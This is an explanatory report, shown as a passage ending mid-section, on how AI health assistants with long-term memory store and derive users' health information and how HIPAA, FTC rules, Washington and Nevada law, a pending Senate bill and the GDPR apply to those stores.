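# Privacy and consent in AI health assistants that remember: ongoing consent, data ownership and deletion under HIPAA and the GDPR

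## What a long-lived health assistant stores and where

An AI health assistant is a chat program, running on a large language model, that people ask about symptoms, test results, medicines and medical bills. The first such programs started each conversation with no record of earlier ones. Several now keep what a user has told them and bring it up weeks or years later, and some also import the user's hospital records and fitness watch readings. A *persistent assistant* is any AI assistant that keeps information about a user between conversations. Its *memory store* is everything it keeps about that user outside the language model.

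A memory store that grows for years can come to resemble a medical file, but no clinician writes it, and the company that holds it is often not covered by HIPAA, the American law on health information held by hospitals, insurers and their contractors. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more widely and sets stricter conditions for health data than for most other kinds. Under either law, what a user has agreed to and what the company must delete depend partly on how many copies exist, who or what wrote them, and which earlier text went into them.

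OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, counted more than 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT health questions in January 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health as users ask millions of medical questions weekly* (2026). By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the figure above 300 million. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) gives the number in its title as a daily count from January, and reports that health care made up more than 5% of all messages. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they include questions about insurance plans as well as symptoms.

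In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated for research. Their language-model classifier found personal health information in 21% of the conversations. This is a broad count, since the largest group consisted of people who gave their age, sex or occupation to frame a health question. About 8% of the health-related conversations touched on stigmatized conditions, including mental illness.

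Maria, an invented user of a persistent assistant, connects her hospital's patient portal in her first week, and the assistant copies her visit notes, lab results and prescriptions. A few days later she types that her doctor has diagnosed her with depression and started her on sertraline, an antidepressant, and asks whether the nausea will pass. Over the next two years she asks about sleep, a half-marathon and a sore knee. Then she asks the assistant to forget the diagnosis.

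### How an assistant remembers

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters or *weights*, which the developer sets during training and which stay fixed while Maria chats. The model computes each reply from its weights and the text it is given, called the *context*, and nothing of the exchange remains in the model afterwards. Changing the weights would take more training, and because many users share one model, a change made for Maria would reach all of them. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) explains that the operator instead stores messages separately and gives them to the model again as context.

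It cannot show everything each time. Ohrimenko puts the context of recent models at between 400,000 and a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and a user of several years can outgrow that, especially one who uploads documents. Long contexts are also expensive to process, and models tend to neglect material in the middle of them. So the software has to choose, and the usual cycle runs like this:

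1. Maria sends a message, and the software saves it in the chat log.
2. The software searches the memory store for related items. A common method uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a question about "my tablets" can bring up a note about sertraline that shares no word with it.
3. The software puts together a context from its standing instructions, the retrieved items, the recent messages and the new one.
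4. The model writes a reply, and the software saves that too.
5. Either at once or later, in the background, a model writes new memories from the conversation, such as "Maria takes sertraline for depression". The software stores them, and they become available to the search the next time Maria writes.

A *derived memory* is text that the model wrote from what the user said. Because retrieved memories are part of the context in which the model writes new ones, it comes to write new memories from old ones. Suppose that in the fourteenth month Maria asks about ibuprofen for her knee and never mentions sertraline. The software retrieves the old note, and the model replies that taking ibuprofen with her antidepressant raises the risk of bleeding. That reply is now a new record of the drug. A summary of the month might then include "avoids ibuprofen because of medication". This entry is based on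 the model's reply, which was based on the old note, and it uses none of Maria's own words.

Ohrimenko shows the same effect in a small test. A user tells a model that they live in Paris, and the software gives the model only the latest five messages each time. The model no longer receives the first message when it writes the eighth, but the eighth still reveals where the user lives, because the model received the first message when it wrote the fourth, and the fourth when it wrote the eighth. A short window therefore doesn't guarantee that old facts disappear. To trace them, an operator needs *provenance*, a record of which earlier items the model received when it wrote a given memory.

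Memory designs differ in how much they derive from the original messages. Some keep every message word for word and only search them. Others, among the five compared in *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), add daily summaries to the messages, rewrite stretches of conversation as short narratives, or keep consolidated summaries without the original text. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes memory that combines structured databases, search by embeddings and outside stores of information. A long-lived assistant also holds data that people wouldn't usually think of as memories. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, counts permissions, login credentials, open tasks and audit records as part of the lasting state that shapes what an assistant does next. For Maria, this includes the permission that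 lets the assistant keep fetching new records from her hospital. The survey also found that researchers have worked more on accumulating and retrieving such state than on governing it or giving it up.

### The places where Maria's diagnosis sits

After two years, the fact that Maria has had depression may exist in all of the following places.

| Place | What it holds about Maria | Where it comes from |
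|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Her message about the diagnosis, and every reply that refers to it | Maria and the model |
| Saved memories | "Takes sertraline for depression" | The model, or Maria when she asks it to remember |
| Summary and health profile | A paragraph on her mood and sleep; an entry in a list of conditions | The model, the synced records and Maria's own edits |
| Embeddings and their index | Lists of numbers computed from the texts above | Software, automatically |
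| Synced records | The hospital's diagnosis, prescriptions and lab results | The patient portal, once she connects it |
| Uploaded files | A visit letter she saved as a PDF | Maria |
| Safety notes | A short note, if she ever wrote about harming herself | A model with a separate safety task |
| Logs and backups | Copies of some of these | The operator's systems |
| Model weights | Possibly traces of her chats | Later training, if the operator uses the chats for it |

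ChatGPT has a counterpart for most of these rows. It keeps a chat until the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already unlinked the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that a 2025 court order made the company preserve chats that users had deleted. A file saved to the user's library remains there even if she deletes the chat in which she uploaded it.

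OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and that deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. Maria would have to delete both, then look through her files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

Users do not write most of these memories themselves. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users, most of them in the United States and Europe, and found that the system had created 96% without any request. Zaman and Hoque found the same for 95% of 7,051 entries. Both teams identified requests by searching the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember this", so they will have missed some unusually worded requests, but hardly enough to change the overall finding.

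The two audits disagree more about content. Zaman and Hoque found health information in 41% of entries. The share in Dash and colleagues' data works out at about 4%, although 35% of participants had some health information saved. Much of the gap comes from how the audits define health information. Zaman and Hoque's figure falls to about 8% without the entries that record only details such as age and occupation, and those on diet, sleep and exercise. Even 4% seems high given OpenAI's stated policy, as Dash and colleagues describe it, of storing sensitive facts such as health information only when the user explicitly asked.

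Zaman and Hoque also noticed that passing complaints were recorded as lasting traits. In one entry, a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Maria had nausea only in her first two weeks on sertraline, but it could likewise be stored as a lasting trait.

Both audits concern the older list of saved memories, which ChatGPT introduced in April 2024. Since April 2025, a background process has also written memories from past chats. OpenAI named the process "dreaming" and released a stronger version in June 2026. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, once July is over the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to a note that the user went there. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that ChatGPT correctly recalled 82.8% of user facts in OpenAI's own tests in 2026, up from 67.9% in 2025. Users can read and correct a summary of what the process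 has written, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. If Maria finds no mention of depression in the summary, the fact may still be stored.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes another store, for emergencies. It holds "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes when a conversation points to suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI stores them separately from ordinary memory and keeps them for a limited time, which it does not specify. Turning memory off does not stop OpenAI from using context for safety in rare, high-risk cases. Most people with depression would never trigger such a note, but Maria might on a bad night.

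Model weights are the only place in the table that does not store records. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Whatever a model learns from this data is spread across its parameters, so the operator has no entry to look up and delete. Ohrimenko treats removing such traces, which researchers call machine unlearning, as a separate problem from deleting stored messages.

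### Health in ChatGPT in November 2026

Synced records need a closer look, because they follow different rules from everything Maria types. Health in ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to American users in July 2026, is a working example. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the help page as it stood in late November, people on the free plan and the three personal paid plans can connect:

- Apple Health on an iPhone or Health Connect on an Android phone, which also pass on data from devices and apps such as Oura, Garmin and MyFitnessPal
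- patient portals of supported US hospital systems
- One Medical, a chain of clinics, and Function Health, a lab-testing service

If Maria lives in the United States, she signs in to her hospital's portal, waits for the data to sync, and then reviews lists of her current conditions, medications and family history. She can confirm what the records contain, add what is missing, or mark a drug as no longer current. She can also ask for a change while chatting, and ChatGPT confirms it in the chat. Her edits affect only her ChatGPT profile, since ChatGPT cannot write to the hospital's files. Two years later, the profile may list sertraline as a past medication while the synced hospital record still lists it as active.

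In the first trial, early in 2026, users had to enter a separate health space, but OpenAI found that more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it. ChatGPT may now draw on the synced data in any conversation, if the user's permission settings allow it. OpenAI gives the example of suggesting a restaurant that suits someone with an allergy. If Maria asked about a wine tasting, ChatGPT could bring up her prescription. It may also send her an update unprompted when new records arrive or when it detects a new trend in her data.

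ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced data, but if memory is on, it can create them from conversations that use the data. If Maria asks what a line in her visit note means and the model explains that it refers to her depression, the exchange is an ordinary chat, and ChatGPT may create a memory from it. Disconnecting the hospital later removes the synced copy from OpenAI's systems within 30 days. The chat stays until she deletes it, and a saved memory made from the chat may remain after both are gone.

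OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November, also allows the company to disclose the information to vendors that host data, run customer service or monitor safety, to parties in a business transaction, and to authorities where the law requires it. OpenAI states that it does not sell the data, and that it does not use synced data to train its foundation models or target advertisements. Depending on the user's settings, it may use conversations that refer to synced data, and material derived from those conversations, to improve its models, which is a change from the July terms.

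### Facts that reveal a diagnosis together

Messages that never mention Maria's diagnosis may also reveal it. If she deletes every message containing "depression" or "sertraline", her log may still show that she asked how long a new tablet takes to work and was told "four to six weeks", that she has a standing Thursday afternoon appointment she keeps from her manager, that she asked whether she could drink at a wedding, and that she was sleeping badly that spring. Each of these has many other possible explanations, but a reader who saw all four would probably guess the diagnosis.

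Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could infer secrets by combining clues from different conversations. They devised 456 secrets and scattered the clues to each among long invented conversations, which averaged 2,893 messages and covered one to three months. The clues to a typical secret were spread across eight sessions. A model that saw only the most telling clue never recovered the secret. When it saw all the clues together, it recovered 96–99% of the secrets by answering multiple-choice questions that it was free to decline. Because the researchers wrote the clues to be sufficient together, the result doesn't show how often ordinary chats reveal secrets this way. It does show that reading messages one at a time is a poor way to judge what a store of them reveals. A person who tells an assistant small things over two years agrees to share each one separately, and may never notice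 when together they become enough to reveal a diagnosis.

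## Which American laws cover the assistant's records

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, regulates certain organizations and the health information they handle, so its protection does not follow a fact about someone's health wherever that fact goes. The Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, an article by the legal scholar Gary Hsuanyu Liu, compares two copies of one prescription list. The pharmacy's copy falls under HIPAA, but the copy in the app that found a coupon for the drugs does not. Maria's diagnosis can likewise be covered in one record and not in another, so whether HIPAA covers a memory store depends on who keeps it and on whose behalf.

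Section 160.103 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines HIPAA's terms, and the other HIPAA sections cited here are also in title 45. A *covered entity* is a health plan, a clearinghouse (a company that converts billing data between formats) or a provider that bills electronically. The HIPAA Journal's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act Advanced by HELP Committee* (2026) notes that providers who accept only out-of-pocket payment can fall outside the law. If Maria sees such a therapist, HIPAA may not cover even the therapist's own files. A *business associate* is a company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits health information for a covered entity. *Protected health information* (PHI) is the identifiable health information that a covered entity or business associate holds in that role.

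### One patient, three assistants

Maria's hospital might offer an assistant in its patient portal and pay a software company to run it. The company would be a business associate because it would keep her memory store for the hospital, and section 164.502(e) requires the hospital to have a written contract with it. If the company rents a language model from one supplier and servers from another, and both suppliers handle PHI, they are also business associates and need the same kind of contract. HIPAA binds the hospital and all of these companies directly, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can penalize any of them.

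Everything in such a memory store that concerns Maria's health is PHI, whoever wrote it. That includes what she types, the fitness data she connects, and derived memories such as "avoids ibuprofen because of medication". No clinician wrote or checked that last entry, but it is still PHI because the company's software created it for the hospital.

Maria chose the assistant herself and connected it by signing in to her hospital's portal. The hospital released the records at her direction, and the assistant's operator holds them for her, so the operator is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy of the records but not the assistant's. OpenAI says the consumer version, Health in ChatGPT, is not meant for clinical use and comes with no business associate agreement. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group,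 called this loss of protection "dangerous" in The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*.

The loss can matter when a company changes owners. The Record describes the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, whose customers learned that their data was for sale. HIPAA lets a hospital pass its records to a buyer without asking patients, because section 164.501 counts mergers and sales among a hospital's ordinary operations. But the buyer must be a covered entity or become one, so HIPAA still applies to the records. HIPAA sets no such condition on the sale of a consumer assistant.

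An assistant that Maria has never used may also hold information about her. Suppose her doctor uses a tool that reads patients' charts, drafts visit notes and remembers earlier visits. The medical practice is the covered entity and the tool's supplier is its business associate, as with the portal assistant. But because Maria isn't the user, she has no memory settings to look at, and the practice decides whether the tool remembers her. If the doctor pastes her chart into a personal account with a company that has signed no agreement, the practice has probably broken HIPAA's Privacy Rule, whatever the company then does with the text.

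OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which it describes as supporting HIPAA compliance, alongside its consumer product. Maria could ask the same question about sertraline in two OpenAI products and leave records covered by different laws.

### What a hospital may do without asking

People often think of HIPAA as a rule that nobody may use their records without permission. Section 164.506(c) in fact lets a covered entity use and disclose PHI for treatment, payment and health care operations without asking the patient. "Operations" is a wide term that section 164.501 defines through a long list, including quality improvement, staff training, audits and business planning. For a memory store that the hospital controls, the rules work out like this:

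| Purpose | Does the hospital need Maria's permission? | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Answering her question, or briefing a specialist who treats her | No | 164.506(c) |
| Supporting a claim to her insurer | No | 164.506(c) |
| Reviewing the assistant's replies for errors | No, as part of operations | 164.501, 164.506(c) |
| Reporting to a public health authority, or obeying a court order | No, within set conditions | 164.512 |
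| Research | Yes, unless an exception applies, such as a review board's waiver | 164.508, 164.512(i) |
| Most marketing, and any sale of PHI | Yes | 164.508(a) |
| Most uses of a therapist's separately kept session notes | Yes | 164.508(a)(2) |

A "yes" in the table means the hospital needs an authorization, HIPAA's signed and revocable form of permission. The last row covers psychotherapy notes, which are only those notes on counseling sessions that a mental health professional keeps apart from the main record. The definition excludes diagnoses and prescriptions, so Maria's depression diagnosis and sertraline prescription are ordinary PHI. Under section 164.522(a), she can ask the hospital to restrict how it uses them, but in most cases the hospital may refuse.

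The *minimum necessary* standard in section 164.502(b) requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request no more PHI than it needs for a permitted purpose. Section 164.514(d) also requires the hospital to decide which staff need which kinds of information, and bars it from using a whole medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it.

In an assistant with memory, the standard affects retrieval, when software picks stored items to give the model. Suppose a billing clerk asks the hospital's assistant why Maria's copayment went up. A search by meaning might return the invoice, a note on her insurance and a summary that mentions depression. The clerk needs only the first two. To comply, the operator would have to limit what the search can reach according to who is asking, because similarity in meaning is a poor guide to what a billing question requires.

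The standard also does not apply when the hospital discloses information to Maria herself or to a provider for treatment. Her doctor's tool can therefore request her full history from another clinic with no minimum necessary limit, even if she is seeing the doctor about her knee.

HHS has just revised the Privacy Rule. The new text appeared on 19 November 2026, takes effect on 19 January 2027 and requires compliance by 19 July 2027, according to *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026). As proposed, the rule would add an exception to the minimum necessary standard for care coordination (Fenwick, *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*), which could let an insurer's care managers see more of a patient's stored history than they can now. The final rule also lets patients send electronic records to personal health apps for free (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*).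 That is convenient for patients like Maria, and it will probably move more records to companies that HIPAA doesn't bind.

### What the hospital's contractor may do with the memories

Section 164.502(a)(3) allows a business associate to use PHI only as its contract with the hospital permits or the law requires. Under section 164.504(e)(2), the contract cannot permit anything that the Privacy Rule would forbid the hospital to do, with two exceptions. It may let the business associate use PHI for its own "proper management and administration", and for *data aggregation*, which means combining the PHI of several covered entities to produce analyses for their operations.

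The regulation has no section on training AI models, so whether training is allowed depends on what the model is for. If the company uses Maria's conversations to tune the hospital's own assistant, the hospital can plausibly count the work as quality improvement, provided the contract allows it and the company uses no more of them than it needs. Training a general model that the company sells to everyone serves the company instead. It doesn't count as data aggregation, because the product is not an analysis for the hospitals that supplied the data. The company might argue that developing its products is part of managing its business, a phrase the regulation does not define, but that reading would allow almost any commercial use and leave the contract limit with little effect. A hospital can avoid the uncertainty by forbidding such training in the contract.

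De-identification offers a clearer route. If the contract allows it, the company may strip the memories of identifying details, and section 164.502(d) then takes the result out of the Privacy Rule. The company can train whatever it likes on that text, and HIPAA does not require anyone to tell Maria. Section 164.514(b) recognizes two methods:

- Under the *safe harbor* method, the company removes 18 kinds of identifier, among them names, phone numbers and all dates more exact than the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the person.
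- Under *expert determination*, a person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that the risk of identification is very small, and documents why.

Safe harbor works better for a table of lab results than for two years of conversation. Software can delete Maria's name, her hospital and the date of her half-marathon, but it would be more likely to leave in the standing Thursday appointment she hides from her manager, her bad knee and the wedding where she wondered about drinking. A colleague who read those details together might well recognize her. Expert determination can account for such combinations, but the expert would have to consider everything stored about each person, not just a list of fields.

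### The Federal Trade Commission and consumer assistants

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is the main federal authority over the consumer assistant that Maria chose. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, which makes a company answerable for what it tells users. For example, OpenAI says it does not train its foundation models on synced records, and the FTC could act if the company broke that promise. Section 5 does not set privacy standards for health data.

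Geoghegan objects in The Record that a company bound only by its own promises can change its terms at any time. That is largely true for data collected in the future, but the FTC has some power over data the company already holds. In its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, a seller of reading programs, the FTC treated it as an unfair practice to apply a looser privacy policy to information collected under a stricter one. This matters more for an assistant that remembers, because its memory can hold conversations from under several versions of the terms. A company that loosened its terms would need to know which of Maria's chats came before the change.

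The FTC also enforces a rule for health records outside HIPAA. In 2009 Congress told the agency to require notice when such records are breached, and the revised *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) has been in force since 29 July 2024. It applies to vendors of *personal health records*, companies that exchange data with those records, and their service providers. It does not apply to organizations acting under HIPAA, which have their own breach rules.

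Under the 2024 definition, a personal health record is an electronic record of a person's identifiable health information that has "the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources" and that is managed, shared and controlled by or primarily for that person. The earlier text covered records that "can be drawn" from multiple sources. Under the new wording, a product that can draw on multiple sources stays covered even if a user never connects a second one. The sources don't all have to supply health information. In a 2021 policy statement, for example, the FTC considered the rule to cover a blood sugar app that takes readings only from the user and dates from her phone's calendar.

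Health in ChatGPT appears to meet the definition easily, since it can import data from several sources and keeps a health profile for its user. It would meet the definition even on Maria's first day, before she had connected anything.

A general assistant that has memory but no health features is harder to classify. It can usually draw on several sources, since people type to it, upload files and connect calendars, but it is unclear whether its maker provides health care services in the loose sense the rule requires. The FTC interprets this broadly to include any online service that offers a way to track conditions, medications, symptoms or mental health, or other health-related tools. An operator could argue that its product is closer to a notebook in which some people happen to write about their health. That argument is weaker if the assistant sorts what users tell it into a health profile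 or raises old symptoms unprompted.

The definition covers records managed primarily for the individual as well as records the individual controls. An operator might also argue that users don't control their records, because ChatGPT saved almost all the memories in the two audits without being asked. But the operator would also have to argue that it doesn't manage the records primarily for its users, and few operators would want to tell the FTC that.

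The rule requires notice after a "breach of security", which the 2024 text makes clear includes a company's own unauthorized disclosures as well as hacking. The FTC had already applied this reading in its first two cases under the rule, both in 2023. It alleged that GoodRx, which offers drug discounts and telehealth, had told Facebook, Google and others about users' prescriptions and health conditions between 2017 and 2020 despite promising not to. GoodRx paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million. Easy Healthcare, the maker of the ovulation tracker Premom, paid $100,000 after the agency alleged that it had shared health data with Google and AppsFlyer, a marketing analytics company, despite its privacy promises. Both settlements also restricted the companies' future conduct.

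If Maria's assistant passed "takes sertraline for depression" to an advertising company without her authorization, its operator would probably face the same kind of case. The operator couldn't rely on a sentence deep in its privacy policy, since the FTC has maintained since 2009 that such buried disclosures don't give people a meaningful choice. It would have to notify Maria within 60 days of discovering the breach and, if 500 or more people were affected, notify the FTC at the same time. But the rule doesn't limit what the operator collects or how long it keeps the data, and it exempts data encrypted to HHS's specifications.

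In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies that offer chatbots, including OpenAI, to provide information under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. The study focuses on children and teenagers, but it also covers how the companies use and share personal information from users' conversations.

### Washington and Nevada

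Two states have gone further with laws on *consumer health data*, their term for identifiable health information outside HIPAA. Most of Washington's My Health My Data Act and Nevada's Senate Bill 370 took effect on 31 March 2024. Wilson Sonsini's *Senator Cassidy Introduces Sweeping Health Privacy Bill* describes Washington's law as covering data collected by entities that HIPAA does not cover. Both laws apply to companies of any size that do business in the state or aim products at people there, and restrict collecting and sharing the data without consent.

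Their definitions differ in a way that affects derived memories. Washington's law covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future health status, and expressly includes health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. If the model inferred Maria's depression from her questions about new tablets, drinking and sleep, that inference would be consumer health data even though she never stated it. Nevada's law covers information that a company *uses* to identify someone's health status. A saved memory that names the diagnosis would almost certainly qualify, but the raw messages about sleep might not if the company only stored them.

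The Washington and Nevada laws also have different HIPAA exemptions. Washington exempts protected health information, so a company that serves hospitals as a business associate must still follow the state law for its consumer app. Nevada exempts persons and entities subject to HIPAA, so the same company could try to argue that the exemption covers its consumer app too.

Washington's health data law lets individuals sue, because a violation also counts as a violation of the state's Consumer Protection Act. Nevada's law leaves enforcement to the state, and HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. If Maria's operator mishandles her memories, she can sue if she lives in Seattle, but in Las Vegas she would have to complain to the attorney general.

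### The Health Information Privacy Reform Act

Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, a physician who chairs the Senate's health committee, introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act (S. 3097) on 4 November 2025 to extend rules like HIPAA's to companies that HIPAA does not cover. The committee approved a heavily rewritten version, known as a substitute, by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026.

Both versions direct HHS, working with the FTC, to write privacy, security and breach rules at least as protective as HIPAA's. They apply to whoever decides why and how to process a person's identifiable health information, including information that no provider ever received. They would cover nearly everything in Maria's memory store, from her synced records to the model's notes. They would also give her some rights over the assistant's records that HIPAA doesn't give her over the hospital's, including,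 according to Liu, a right to have a company delete her health data within 30 days.

Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the texts, finds that the substitute added:

- a deadline of 18 months after enactment for HHS to issue the main rules
- limits on collecting and keeping health information beyond what is reasonably necessary
- written, revocable authorization for any sale, license, transfer or marketing of the data
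- a ban on giving the data to government bodies without a warrant, subpoena or similar order
- coverage of precise location data that suggests a person sought health care
- a ban on re-identifying people, and a de-identification standard that safe harbor alone no longer meets

The substitute also turned planned guidance on AI into binding rules. *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (Budhraja, 2026), a post on a health data company's site, quotes the new text, which requires HHS to write minimum necessary rules for AI covering whatever health information a company uses to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model. Budhraja argues that the word "operate" is important. Rules about training alone would not apply when software gathers Maria's memories for a reply. A rule about operating a model could limit how many memories the software may gather, which would extend the billing clerk's problem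 to consumer assistants.

The committee also removed two duties that were in the U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2025) as introduced. Both would have taken effect a year after enactment without waiting for HHS. A company that obtained someone's hospital records through her right of access would have had to tell her beforehand, in plain language, that HIPAA would no longer protect them, and to get her consent before selling them. A company whose technology generated wellness data, such as step counts, would have had to give a similar warning and let users opt out. The records notice was written for cases like Maria's, but the bill would now leave HHS to decide whether she gets a similar notice. The substitute does require authorization for sales, which replaces part of what was removed.

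Neither chamber has passed the bill. IFEBP's legislative tracker, *S 3097*, lists its last step as 4 August 2026, when it went onto the Senate calendar as number 538. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Cassidy or another member would have to reintroduce it. Even if Congress passed it this month, the main rules would not be due until the middle of 2028. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a narrower proposal to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems.

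### Should HIPAA's rules extend to consumer assistants?

The first argument for extension is that, as Liu observes, most people assume the law protects the health information on their phones as it protects their medical records. Someone who acts on that belief tells an assistant things she would otherwise tell only her doctor, so her consent rests partly on a mistake. Cassidy says in The HIPAA Journal that watches and apps raise privacy concerns that did not exist when it was "just a patient and a doctor in an exam room". The Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns on digital rights, welcomed the committee's vote, according to MLex's *Center for Democracy & Technology applauds US Senate movement* (2026). A federal minimum would also help people in states without a law like Washington's, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

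Liu mainly doubts whether the rules would survive in court. S. 3097 contains few obligations and leaves the substance to HHS. The agency's last attempt to extend health privacy, a 2024 rule on reproductive health records, lasted about a year before a federal judge in Texas struck it down. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The bill would give HHS explicit authority, which it lacked in 2024, but Liu expects the agency to write narrow rules and borrow heavily from HIPAA because it fears lawsuits.

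Borrowing HIPAA's rules also has a drawback, in Liu's view, because HIPAA treats all PHI almost alike. A fertility log and a step count would get the same default protection, although the log reveals far more. Liu would scale the duties to what the data reveals. This is persuasive for a single item but harder to apply to a memory store, since the experiment with scattered clues found that messages which reveal nothing alone can together give away a secret. A rule that protected Maria's sertraline note but not her questions about sleep and alcohol would protect her diagnosis poorly. Any sliding scale would have to measure what the whole store reveals, and HHS has no established way of doing that.

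The weakness most relevant to consent is that HIPAA is itself a permissive law. It lets hospitals use records for treatment, payment and operations without asking, on the assumption that patients expect those uses when they seek care. S. 3097 would direct HHS to permit uses that match a person's "reasonable expectations", but an assistant's purpose is less settled than a hospital's. Maria might expect the assistant to remember sertraline when she asks about ibuprofen, and be dismayed when it mentions the drug in a conversation about a wine tasting. In both cases the company is using the same memory to personalize a reply, which is what the product is for. If HHS defined the permitted use as personalization, the law would allow both. To allow only the first, HHS would have to tie the permission to the purpose for which she disclosed the fact, and HIPAA has few provisions it could copy for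 that.

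## How the GDPR treats a growing store of health data

Suppose that Maria lives in Lisbon instead. Much of her American case depended on what kind of company held each record, but that matters far less in Portugal because the GDPR applies to organisations of every kind. Article 3 extends it to companies with no European office if they offer their service to people in the EU. Article 2 exempts Maria's own use of the assistant as a purely personal activity, but under recital 18 (part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble) the exemption does not cover the company that supplies the tool. A company that breaks the basic rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 82 also lets Maria sue for compensation, which HIPAA does not.

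The GDPR's rules depend mainly on what the data reveals. Article 9 forbids processing *special categories* of data, including data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Processing covers almost anything a company can do with data, including storing it.

### When a chat remark becomes health data

Article 4(15) defines *data concerning health* as personal data about someone's physical or mental health, including the health care they receive, that reveal information about their health status. Recital 35 extends this to past and future health, whatever the source. Maria's message about her diagnosis is therefore health data as soon as the assistant stores it, just like the hospital's entry. Data that reveal an illness only by inference are harder to classify, and the EU's Court of Justice has addressed them in two rulings.

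Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner. Names are not among the special categories of data listed in Article 9, but a reader can often work out someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The Court held that data which reveal a sensitive fact through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction" also belong to those categories.

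The Court applied this reasoning to health in case C-21/23, decided on 4 October 2024. A German pharmacy was selling medicines through Amazon's marketplace. Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* recounts that a rival pharmacist asked the courts to stop the sales until customers could consent to the use of their health data. The Court held that the order data are health data, according to lawyer Thomas Helbing's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-21/23, Lindenapotheke*. MediaLaws' *Comment on CJEU C-21/23 "Lindenapotheke"* notes that the dispute concerned non-prescription medicines, which people often buy for relatives or to keep at home. The judges considered it enough that the medicine was probably for the customer, rejecting the argument of the Advocate General, who advises the Court, that such orders allow only hypothetical conclusions about the buyer's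 health.

Under this ruling, orders in Maria's name for sertraline and hay fever tablets are clearly health data. Her question about how long a new tablet takes to work probably is too, because her account links it to her. Her question about whether she can drink at a wedding reveals very little by itself. But a language model that can read two years of her messages is very good at comparison and deduction, as the experiment with scattered clues showed. If the test is what the data can reveal, the operator would be wise to treat the whole store as health data.

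The problem with that conclusion is that nearly any long record of someone's life reveals something about their health, even through shopping lists or the hours at which they write, and neither ruling sets a minimum probability for the deduction. A strict reading would put much of the digital economy under Article 9. A looser one would need a limit, and it is hard to see how a company could apply it message by message.

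Health data also includes what the model infers, even when the inference is wrong. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so a derived memory reading "possibly depressed" would be health data even if the user was only tired. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces Britain's closely similar version of the GDPR, published a report on AI agents in January 2026. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that an agent may infer sensitive facts while working on an unrelated task. The ICO expects organisations to check for this in advance, then either find a legal ground for the inferences and tell people about them, or prevent the system from making them.

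### Two legal grounds for each use

Any use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, such as consent, a contract or a legal duty. For health data, the company also needs an Article 9 exception. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice confirmed in case C-667/21 that satisfying Article 9 does not make up for a missing Article 6 basis.

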